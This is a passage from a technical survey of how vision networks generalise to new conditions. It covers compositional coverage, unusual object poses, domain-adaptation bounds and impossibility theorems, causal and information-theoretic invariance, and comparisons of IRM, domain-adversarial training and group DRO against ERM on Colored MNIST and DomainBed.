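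In experiments by Uselis and colleagues, networks did much better on unseen combinations when they were trained on more combinations. Accuracy was no better than chance when training covered less than a tenth of the combinations, 60% to 80% at moderate coverage, and above 90% on most datasets when training covered more than three-quarters. These figures are biased upwards because the researchers used the test images to choose which version of each network to keep. The network design may have lowered them, however. Uselis and colleagues used one network with shared layers to predict both factors, in order to encourage the reuse of features, but separate networks did better in experiments by Madan and colleagues.

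The coverage needed also varies by factor. With three values per factor and two pairings for each value, accuracy on new combinations fell by about 78% for naming digits but by only 3% for naming the orientation of a shape in another dataset.

Uselis and colleagues explain the improvement by the geometry of the representation. At high coverage, the vector for an image was close to a sum of one vector for each factor, for instance

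u(blue square) = u(blue) + u(square).

If this holds exactly, a network can handle combinations missing from its training data. Suppose training includes a red square, a red circle and a blue circle. Then

u(blue square) = u(blue circle) + u(red square) − u(red circle),

so the three familiar vectors determine the vector for the new combination. Uselis and colleagues prove that, when the vectors for the individual values are sufficiently independent, two pairings per value are enough for a linear classifier to label every new combination correctly.

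A representation with this structure is equivariant to colour, meaning that changing red to blue adds the same vector whatever the shape. A classifier can then ignore colour by using only the directions in which the shapes differ. A network can therefore generalise to new combinations without a fully invariant representation, which may be why a shared network can do well when coverage is high enough.

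Networks trained on only two pairings per value did not develop the additive structure that the theorem assumes, so the theorem does not imply that two pairings are enough in practice. Pretraining on large datasets helps only partly. Uselis and colleagues found approximately additive representations in CLIP and in DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels. With two pairings per value, the better of these two models exceeded 90% accuracy for some factors in every dataset, but no model generalised perfectly.

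### Familiar objects in unusual poses

In the grid experiments, every viewpoint appears in training with some object. An overturned bus is a harder test, because few training images show any vehicle from that angle. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies, including one by Alcorn and colleagues (2019), that found that accuracy drops substantially in such poses. *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (Abbas and Deny) tested 38 networks on objects rendered in unusual orientations, and accuracy fell by 29.5% on average.

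Whether a network recognises an object in a new orientation depends partly on the kind of rotation. Turning a photograph flat on a table rearranges the same visible surfaces, while turning the object itself can hide its most recognisable side. Ollikka and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Abbas and Deny, networks trained on rotated images coped well with the first kind of rotation but not with the second. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper and Harari (2021) also found that training on more familiar objects improved recognition in new orientations only when these were flat rotations of familiar orientations.

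Ollikka and colleagues compared people with networks on 147 rendered images of 51 kinds of object. The viewer chose between two names for each object, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Half of the people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds before a flickering pattern replaced it. Everyone then saw the same images again with no time limit.

| Viewer | Upright, % correct | Unusual pose, % correct |
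|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

The best of the five vision networks, trained on 3.6 billion images, scored only 70.1% on objects in unusual poses. Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to people with unlimited time, so even in 2024 not all large models had this weakness. It is unclear from the experiment whether Gemini's advantage came from its training images, its design or something else. Newer versions have since replaced the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the table, so these scores do not describe current systems.

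The choice of poses made the test harder for networks. The researchers picked 45 of the 96 rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, had misidentified them, and they also took the wrong answer options from EfficientNet's guesses. The five vision networks averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet had identified correctly, compared with 54.2% on those it had misidentified. People with unlimited time were almost always right on both sets, so the selection explains only part of the gap between people and networks.

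People who had only 40 milliseconds to view each image were about as accurate as the vision networks, but they made different mistakes. All five networks labelled a stretcher in an unusual pose as a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people got it right. The networks correctly identified a jellyfish whose outline resembled a lampshade, but people struggled with it. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail, in line with the dispute over texture and local shape, but they base this on looking at examples qualitatively.

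### What rendered images can show about photographs

A rendered test can show what caused an error. Ollikka and colleagues used the same 3D model, without a background, for the upright and the rotated image, so only the rotation can explain the difference in accuracy. The five vision networks scored between 91.1% and 100% when the objects were turned by only 10 degrees, which rules out the artificial look of the images as the cause. The grid experiments gave similar results for rendered cars and for photographs of real toys and household goods, so the benefit of more combinations does not depend on rendering.

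Such tests cannot predict how often a system will fail on ordinary photographs, because that depends on how often unusual poses occur, and the test images were chosen partly because a network got them wrong. EfficientNet itself failed on 14.5% of random poses, but real objects do not take random poses, and most cars stand on their wheels. Photographs also have backgrounds, which may help a network recognise an overturned car on a road or mislead it, as the beach did with the cow.

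The objects in the grid experiments are also rigid. Madan and colleagues point out that people and animals can move their limbs while the viewpoint stays the same, which adds another factor to the grid. Real scenes vary in many factors at once. Ten kinds of object, eight viewpoints, five levels of light and four types of weather make 1,600 combinations, and covering three-quarters would take 1,200. Uselis and colleagues varied only two labelled factors at a time. They expect more factors to be harder, but did not test whether or how the necessary share of combinations changes as factors are added.

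## What can theory guarantee about new conditions?

A guarantee here is a proof that a model's error under new conditions stays below some number. Most of these proofs concern domain adaptation from a source domain, which supplies the labelled training images, to a target domain, where the model will be used. Every proof assumes something about how the two domains are related, and developers often cannot check that assumption without labels from the target domain.

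### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on which many later training methods rest. It covers tasks with two possible answers, such as whether an image shows a pedestrian, and a fixed set H of classifiers, such as all the networks with one architecture. For every classifier h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + λ.

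- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h in the source and target domains.
- D is the HΔH-divergence. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the source images and some share of the target images. D is twice the largest difference between these shares that any pair in H can produce.
- λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in H can achieve. Call that classifier h*.

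The proof uses the triangle inequality for errors. If h is wrong about an image, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. Let ε(h, h*) be the share of images on which h and h* disagree.

1. In the target domain, ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
2. By the definition of D, ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½D.
3. Where h and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).
4. Putting these together gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

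A developer can estimate the source error from labelled source images. Estimating the divergence takes only unlabelled images from both domains, because the divergence depends on how well a classifier can tell the domains apart. If the best such classifier mistakes 30% of daytime images for night and 30% of night images for day, then D = 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. With a source error of 5%, the bound on the target error is 45% plus λ. Finding the best domain classifier is computationally intractable, and a poorer one makes the divergence look smaller than it is. Estimating λ requires labelled target images.

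Estimating D from a limited sample adds a further term,

4√((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of images from each domain, 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of images that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For v = 1,000, a million images per domain and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 0.68. Large networks have much higher VC dimensions, so the formula cannot give them a useful error rate.

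For raw images, the divergence is also likely to be very large. Suppose H contains one classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" and another that answers "pedestrian" for every night image and no daytime image. They disagree on all the night images and none of the daytime ones, so ½D = 1 and the bound permits any error. Many methods therefore apply the bound to the representation instead of the image. They train a network to keep the source error low while giving both domains the same distribution of vectors, which makes D zero.

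### Why matching the distributions is not enough

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this strategy succeeds completely and the classifier still fails. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 0 up to −½ and label 1 above it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 from there on. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, makes no errors in either domain.

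The feature map adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly.

| Domain | Original input | Label | Mapped input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Source | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Target | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Target | 1.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The two domains have opposite labels at every mapped value except 0.5, so any prediction there is correct in one domain and wrong in the other. A classifier's source and target error rates therefore sum to 1, and a classifier with no source errors is wrong about every target input.

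The example is consistent with the bound. For classifiers that output 1 inside an interval, ½D was 1 and λ was 0 before the mapping, and afterwards ½D was 0 and λ was 1. The mapping moved the whole penalty from the divergence, which a developer can estimate, to λ, which can't be estimated without target labels. It also turned covariate shift into concept shift. One rule labelled both domains correctly before the mapping, but afterwards the same representation had different labels in the two domains.

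A vision network would fail in the same way if it gave night images with pedestrians the vectors of empty roads by day, and gave night images of empty roads the vectors of pedestrians by day. If pedestrians appeared in half the daytime images and half the night images, the two distributions of vectors could match perfectly, and nobody could detect the swap from the daytime labels and the unlabelled night images.

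### When the class shares differ

Matching the distributions also causes errors whenever one domain has more of some class than the other. If the vectors have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier predicts each class at the same rate in both. In the driving data of Mahin and colleagues, the share of people rises from about 10% by day to 29% at night. A classifier that labels a fraction q of the objects "person" misclassifies at least a fraction |q − 0.10| of them by day and |q − 0.29| at night, so its two error rates sum to at least 0.19 for any q.

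Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T))².

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. d(Y_S, Y_T) compares the class shares in the two domains, and d(Z_S, Z_T) compares the representations. The bound applies when the class shares are at least as far apart as the representations. Matching the representations more closely reduces d(Z_S, Z_T) and so raises the minimum joint error.

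This bound can be very loose. For shares of 10% and 29% and a perfect match, it gives a joint error of about 0.02, far below the 0.19 from simple counting. In the example with the two intervals, the class shares are equal and the bound is 0, although the errors sum to 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not necessarily the tightest possible. The direction of the effect is still clear, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that learn invariant representations while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when class shares differ.

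Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in three collections of digit images with different class shares, using a network trained to make the domains indistinguishable. Accuracy in the target domain rose within ten iterations, then declined slowly while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory, but the decline could have other causes, such as overfitting to the source domain.

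One possible remedy is to match the representations of each class separately. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) therefore replaces the 2010 bound's divergence between image distributions with one between the joint distributions of images and labels. Measuring this joint divergence requires labels from every domain.

### Predictions from the causes of the label

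The divergence bound treats any change of distribution alike. Causal theory starts from the idea that some relationships stay fixed when conditions change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider a quantity Y, a set of measurements that might predict it, and data from several environments, or domains. If X_C contains all the direct causes of Y, then in every environment

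Y = g(X_C, ε),

where the function g and the distribution of the error ε stay the same and ε is independent of X_C. The environments may differ through interventions, meaning outside changes to the system, on anything except Y itself. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear models and extend it to some cases with hidden variables.

Suppose that Y is a car's braking distance. Speed and road grip cause it, and a skid mark is one of its effects. A prediction from speed and grip has an error variance of 1 m² everywhere. A prediction from the skid mark has an error variance of 0.1 m² on asphalt, where the marks are clear, and 10 m² on gravel. A developer with data only from asphalt would choose the skid mark, and on gravel would get ten times the error variance of the prediction from speed and grip.

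Peters and colleagues look for causes by testing sets of measurements and keeping those whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. They then select only the measurements common to all the surviving sets. This prevents false discoveries with a chosen probability, but the method may find nothing if the environments are too similar. If they are identical, even predictions from effects have stable errors, so the causes cannot be identified from the data.

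The invariance can fail if the developer omits a direct cause, or if a hidden factor that influences Y changes between environments. Even if the true g is fixed, a learned version of it can be inaccurate for new inputs. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that, with limited data, training may favour a simple function that fits well where training inputs are common but poorly where the new inputs lie.

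In vision, the label is often a cause of the image. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of a handwritten 7, where the writer's intention to write a 7 leads to the movements that produce the image. They call predicting a cause from its effect "anticausal". The stable relationship is then p(x|y), the appearance of each class, while p(y|x), which the classifier needs, changes with how common each class is.

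Suppose a person is four times as likely as another object to produce the blurred shape in the earlier example of label shift. If people make up 10% of objects, Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 × 0.10/0.90, or a 31% probability that the shape is a person. If they make up 29%, the probability is 62%. A developer who knows the new class shares can use Bayes' rule to correct for the change, provided p(x|y) stays the same.

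Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, note that if the label causes everything in the image, no part of the image is a cause of the label. A predictor restricted to direct causes then has no inputs and must give every image the same answer. If the label is instead whatever an annotator wrote down after looking at the picture, the image causes the label, but the causes may include any pixel that the annotator used, so the theory does not identify which features to ignore.

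Jiang and Veitch obtain a useful invariant predictor by allowing fewer kinds of change between domains. In the cow example, the animal and the background both cause the image, and a hidden factor, such as local farming practice, links cows to grass. Only the distribution of this factor may vary between domains. In this setting, a classifier is invariant if replacing the background would never change its output. They use an earlier theorem that if all domains have the same class proportions, the invariant classifier with the lowest risk in any training domain also has the lowest risk of all invariant classifiers in every other domain.

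This guarantee applies to an ideal classifier. Training cannot enforce the condition directly, because the data do not include versions of each photograph with other backgrounds. Jiang and Veitch instead train two outputs, one meant to be stable and the other to capture what varies, and penalise statistical dependence between them among images with the same label. They acknowledge that this independence does not ensure that the outputs separate stable from varying features correctly. An invariant classifier can also be far from the best one for a particular domain, since it ignores backgrounds even where they reliably predict the label.

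### Invariance by discarding information

Achille and Soatto do not use separate domains or a causal diagram. Their inequality for a sufficient representation z, I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y), follows in four steps:

1. The representation can learn about the label y and the nuisance n only through the image x, so I(z; x) ≥ I(z; y, n).
2. The information about the pair splits into two parts: I(z; y, n) = I(z; n) + I(z; y|n), where the last term is the information about the label once n is known.
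3. Because n is independent of the label, knowing n cannot reduce what z tells about y, so I(z; y|n) ≥ I(z; y).
4. Sufficiency means I(z; y) = I(x; y). Substituting this and rearranging gives the inequality.

Suppose that half of all images show a pedestrian, so the label carries 1 bit of information, and that four equally common types of weather carry another 2 bits. A sufficient representation that holds 3 bits may record the exact type of weather. One that holds 2 bits can record at most 1 bit about the weather, such as whether it is wet or dry, and one that holds only 1 bit can record nothing about it.

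Achille and Soatto also prove that, for any sufficient representation, some nuisance makes the inequality almost an equality. The gap is at most the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the image, which is usually small. Surplus information is therefore almost entirely information about some nuisance, and the sufficient representation that keeps the least information about the image is also the most invariant.

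Training can encourage this by minimising H(y|z) + β·I(z; x), where H(y|z) is the remaining uncertainty about the label y given the representation z, and β sets how strongly training penalises the information z keeps about the input x. A narrow or noisy layer also limits how much information passes through, which makes the representation more invariant as long as it remains sufficient for predicting the label.

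The argument assumes that the true distribution of images and labels is known, but training uses a finite sample. Achille and Soatto split the expected training loss into four terms. One term is negative and measures the information that the weights hold about the particular training labels beyond any general pattern. A network can reduce its loss by memorising labels, and large networks can fit even random ones. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that the representation is sufficient for new images.

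Achille and Soatto penalise the information in a network's weights to prevent memorising. Memorising requires information that grows in proportion to the number of images, whereas describing the underlying distribution requires only a limited amount. On randomly labelled photographs, increasing the penalty caused a sharp change from memorising to failing to fit, as their theory predicted. They also show that less information in the weights makes the representation more invariant, but only under simplifying assumptions, such as a particular kind of noise in the weights. They describe the resulting bound on test error as vacuous under their model.

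A representation that is sufficient for the training images may not be sufficient for images from new conditions. In the earlier example of red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, colour and shape each carry log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits if the classes are equally common. A sufficient representation must hold at least this much information, so minimising information does not favour shape over colour. Achille and Soatto do not explicitly assume that training and test images share a distribution, but they do assume sufficiency, which they note may be unattainable if the test distribution is entirely different.

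### What no algorithm can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can, in general, avoid the terms in the 2010 bound by making cleverer use of unlabelled target images. The assumptions of a small divergence and a small λ are together enough for learning. Covariate shift, the assumption that p(y|x) is the same in both domains, cannot replace either of them.

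An example shows why a small λ is necessary. Two hundred evenly spaced points on a line alternate between source and target, and each classifier answers 1 to the left of some threshold and 0 to the right. Any interval contains almost equal numbers of source and target points, so ½D is 0.01. All the source points have label 0. The target points might all have label 0 or all have label 1, and covariate shift holds in both cases because no point belongs to both domains. An algorithm without target labels receives the same data in both cases, so it makes the same predictions. Its target error rates in the two cases therefore sum to 1, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

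The theorem extends this to randomly drawn samples. For every algorithm and every sample size, some labelling of the target domain gives an error of at least ½ with probability at least ½, even though the divergence is tiny and covariate shift holds.

A small λ does not help either if the divergence is large. Suppose the target domain lies entirely within a region that contains 1% of the source images, as night images might in a mostly daytime collection. Changing a classifier's answers throughout that region changes its source error by at most one percentage point. Two opposite labellings of the target can therefore each have a classifier that does well in both domains, and the available data do not show which labelling is correct.

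Developers sometimes reweight the source images so that those resembling the target count for more. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give two examples with almost the same divergence and λ. Reweighting reduces the target error from 1 to 0 as the samples grow in one example, but increases it from 0 to 1 in the other. In the harmful case, the same inputs have opposite labels in the two domains, and developers cannot detect this from unlabelled target images.

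These theorems concern only the worst case, and the paper itself states that adaptation works in practice. Real images also have structure that alternating points on a line lack. But Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the number of images required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these images can be unlabelled ones from the target domain.

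### Guarantees from many training domains

In domain generalisation there are no target images at all, so a developer cannot even estimate the divergence. A guarantee then has to treat the training domains as a sample from some wider family of domains. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) shows that, without restrictions on this family, the standard argument from observed cases to new ones breaks down. If the images of each class follow a Gaussian distribution in every domain, the argument works again for linear classifiers, given a number of training domains proportional to

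k²(d + ln(k/δ)) / α²,

where k is the number of classes, d the number of dimensions of the data, α the permitted error in the estimate and 1 − δ the probability of success. For two classes, 100 dimensions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 41,000, before multiplication by an unspecified constant. PACS, the benchmark of four picture styles, provides three training domains. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the paper reports successful experiments on data that do not satisfy it.

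The number of domains required depends on both the classifiers and the family of domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) introduces a measure of this dependence, the domain shattering dimension, and proves upper and lower limits on the number required. These limits nearly match in the hardest cases. More general theories still need an assumption about what connects old and new conditions. According to *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026), tolerating some errors or drawing the training and test conditions at random does not remove this requirement.

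Labels from the target domain reduce the dependence on such assumptions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse training that gives weight α to errors on labelled target images and 1 − α to errors on source images. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½D + λ), a bound that shrinks as the target images receive more weight. However, putting more weight on a small target sample makes the error estimate noisier, which is a reason to keep some weight on the source.

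A developer can also use target labels to measure the error directly. If the test uses 1,000 randomly chosen images that played no part in training, the measured error will be within 4.3 percentage points of the true error with 95% probability. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages. It requires no assumption about the source domain or λ, but it holds only while the images in use come from the same distribution as the 1,000.

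## Do training penalties that enforce invariance work?

A developer with images from several domains can change the training loss to favour rules that hold in every domain. Several such losses work on small constructed tasks, but none has clearly and repeatedly beaten well-tuned ordinary training (ERM) on standard benchmarks of photographs.

### Five alternatives to ERM

In the formulas below, Φ is the part of the network that computes the representation, w is the last layer, and R_e is the average loss in training domain e. When the domains are the same size, ERM minimises ΣR_e.

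*Domain-adversarial training.* Ganin and colleagues (2016) proposed this method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It aims to shrink the divergence term in the 2010 bound on target error. The network gains a second classifier, which predicts from the representation which domain an image came from. A training step then works as follows:

1. The last layer predicts the label and the domain classifier predicts the domain, both from the same vector.
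2. Each of the two adjusts its own weights to reduce its own error.
3. The earlier layers receive a gradient, or correction signal, from both. A gradient reversal layer multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by −λ, so the earlier layers change in the direction that makes the domains harder to tell apart.

If L is the domain classifier's loss, Φ and w minimise ΣR_e − λL while the domain classifier minimises L.

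*Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) introduced CORAL, which compares the domains directly with a formula and so needs no second classifier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested a version that matches both the means and the covariances of the representation, where a covariance measures how two of the representation's numbers vary together. For two domains with mean vectors m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, the penalty has the form ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + ‖C₁ − C₂‖². Matching means and covariances is a weaker requirement than making the domains indistinguishable, because two distributions can share both and still differ.

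Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group, max_g R_g, instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) apply it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Training gives more weight to the groups that currently have the highest loss. The groups can be domains or finer divisions, such as every combination of animal and background.

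Risk extrapolation (Krueger et al., 2020) adds the variance of the domain losses to the objective, which becomes ΣR_e + β·Var(R₁, …, R_m). This penalises a rule that works much better in one domain than in another.

*Invariant risk minimisation (IRM).* Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation on which the same last layer is the best possible one in every domain. Formally, they minimise ΣR_e(w∘Φ) on the condition that w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in each domain separately. Checking that condition means solving a new optimisation problem for every domain at every step, so they also propose a practical version, IRMv1. Φ now outputs the prediction itself, w is a single number fixed at 1, and training minimises

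Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ·(slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

For the usual losses, the slope is zero when no rescaling of the output would reduce the loss in that domain.

### Colored MNIST worked through

Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from pictures of handwritten digits, changing each one in three steps:

1. Give the picture the label 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9.
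2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the picture red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colours in a fixed share of cases. This share is 20% in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Follow the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

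Across both training domains, the colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the pictures and the digit for 75%. As with the cows and camels, the rule with the lowest training error follows the stronger cue, so ERM produces a network that relies on colour. An invariant rule can reach at most 75% accuracy because the flipped labels are chosen at random.

Matching the representations across domains does not remove the colour. About half the pictures in each training domain are red, so a representation that records only colour has the same distribution in both. Neither domain-adversarial training nor CORAL penalises it. Matching the domains separately for each label would expose the difference, because 80% of the pictures with label 1 are red in one domain and 90% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of matching could in principle solve the task as well as IRM.

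The result of group DRO depends on the choice of groups. If the groups are the two training domains, the colour rule has a worst-group error of 20% and the digit rule 25%, so group DRO still favours colour. If they are the four combinations of label and colour, the colour rule misclassifies every picture in two of the groups, while the digit rule misclassifies a quarter of the pictures in each group. Group DRO then favours the digit, but only because somebody has already identified the spurious feature and labelled it.

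Risk extrapolation and IRM do not need such labels. The digit rule has the same loss in both training domains, so the variance penalty is zero. For IRM, write label and colour as +1 or −1, and let a rule output c times the colour. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope in a domain is

c² − c(1 − 2p),

where p is the share of pictures whose colour disagrees with the label. It is zero when c = 1 − 2p, which is 0.6 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second, so only the useless c = 0 satisfies both. For a rule based on the digit, p is 0.25 everywhere, and c = 0.5 satisfies both domains. Compromising on c = 0.7 for colour gives slopes of −0.07 and +0.07 and a total penalty of 0.0098λ. Its total loss is 0.51, against 0.75 for the digit rule, so λ must exceed about 24 before the objective favours the digit over this colour rule.

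The measured accuracies were close to these predictions.

| Training | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM's training accuracy was above the 85% achievable from colour alone, probably because the network memorised some noisy labels. IRM had lower training accuracy than ERM, but its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a network given no colour information.

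*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that, in this comparison, Arjovsky and colleagues used test-domain accuracy to help choose IRM's settings, including λ, but chose ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings for both methods at random, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they chose a network by its training objective, as a developer without test images would have to, its test loss was notably higher than that of a model that always outputs zero.

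### Theoretical objections to IRM

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) ask how many training domains invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs. In their model, each image is a mixture of invariant features and d_E environmental features. The label determines the average of the invariant features in the same way in every domain, but how it determines the average of the environmental features differs between domains. If the mixture is linear and there are more than d_E training domains, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor. With d_E or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the invariant one.

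With few training domains, a penalty can accept a combination of background features as invariant. Suppose there are two domains, and in images of cows a grass feature averages 1 in the first and 2 in the second, while a blue-sky feature averages 2 in the first and 1 in the second. For camels, the averages are the same numbers with a minus sign. Each feature varies between domains, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both, so it passes as invariant. A third domain in which both features average 1 for cows would show that the sum varies too, because it would average 2 there. Real photographs have very many background features, and a benchmark such as PACS offers three training domains.

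Arjovsky and colleagues prove a similar condition for linear regression, which requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different domains. Here d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent directions it keeps. For d = 100 and r = 50, that is more than 52 domains. They call the theorem pessimistic because two domains were enough in the colour experiment.

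For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly minimise the IRM objective yet behave like an ERM model on almost all images from sufficiently different domains. The predictor uses the invariant features on images like those in the training domains, and the penalty is computed only on training images, so it does not reflect the failure elsewhere. If the environmental correlations reverse, accuracy falls almost to zero. The proof extends to similar objectives, including risk extrapolation. It shows that such predictors exist, but not that gradient descent would find them.

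Kamath and colleagues' objection concerns the gap between IRM and its practical version, IRMv1. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, and assume unlimited data. The digit now disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment, while the colour disagrees in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment. In the table, "IRMv1 limit" is the solution that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows. The first two columns show how strongly each predictor favours the label that the digit indicates, and the others show its loss.

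| Method | Colour agrees with digit | Colour disagrees | Training loss (two domains) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 limit | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical penalty made the predictor depend more on colour than ERM did. The penalty tests only whether rescaling the whole output would help. The full condition also requires each output value to mean the same thing in every domain, which is not true of this predictor. Adding training domains with colour disagreement below 28% does not solve the problem, because the resulting predictor stays the same however many are added.

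All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers here and differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally well. Sampling error is also a problem, because changing the disagreement rates by half a percentage point or less turned the limiting solution for one set of domains into a predictor that always outputs zero, though a moderate λ can tolerate some noise.

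Some results in the same paper favour the original idea. In the two-bit problem, any two different training domains are enough for full IRM to identify every invariant predictor. However, the invariant predictor that performs best in training may not perform best elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant predictors in which the one with the lower training loss has the higher loss in the worst domain.

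### DomainBed: a comparison under equal conditions

Before 2020, researchers tested these methods with different networks and often did not report how they chose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare nine methods on seven datasets. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, were variants of the digit pictures. The others were PACS, VLCS (photographs from four older collections), Office-Home (pictures of household and office objects in four styles), Terra Incognita (the camera-trap images from Beery and colleagues) and DomainNet (a much larger collection in several styles).

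Every domain served as the test domain once. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. They compared three rules for choosing among the 20:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on unused images from the training domains.
- *Leave-one-domain-out* withholds each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the withheld domains.
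- *Test-domain validation* uses images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
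| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method they tested beat the average accuracy of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by more than one percentage point under any model-selection rule. ERM also exceeded the best published results they had found for four of the datasets. They suspect this is due to a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning, and add that older methods might gain from the same improvements.

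Averages over such different datasets can mislead. IRM trails ERM by one point under training-domain validation, and 0.8 of that comes from DomainNet alone, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. IRM leads by 0.3 points under test-domain validation, but only because of Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%.

Results on Colored MNIST also depend heavily on how settings are chosen. When they were chosen using held-out images from the training domains, which favour the colour rule, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%. When the domain with reversed colours is the test domain, the colour rule is right 10% of the time. When that domain is used for training, colour predicts almost nothing in the pooled data, so ERM relies on the digit and can reach 75%. Averaged over the three test domains, this gives ERM 53.3%, close to its observed score. When settings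 were chosen using test images, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM can therefore find the invariant rule, but validation on the training domains did not identify the settings it needed.

### Results since 2020

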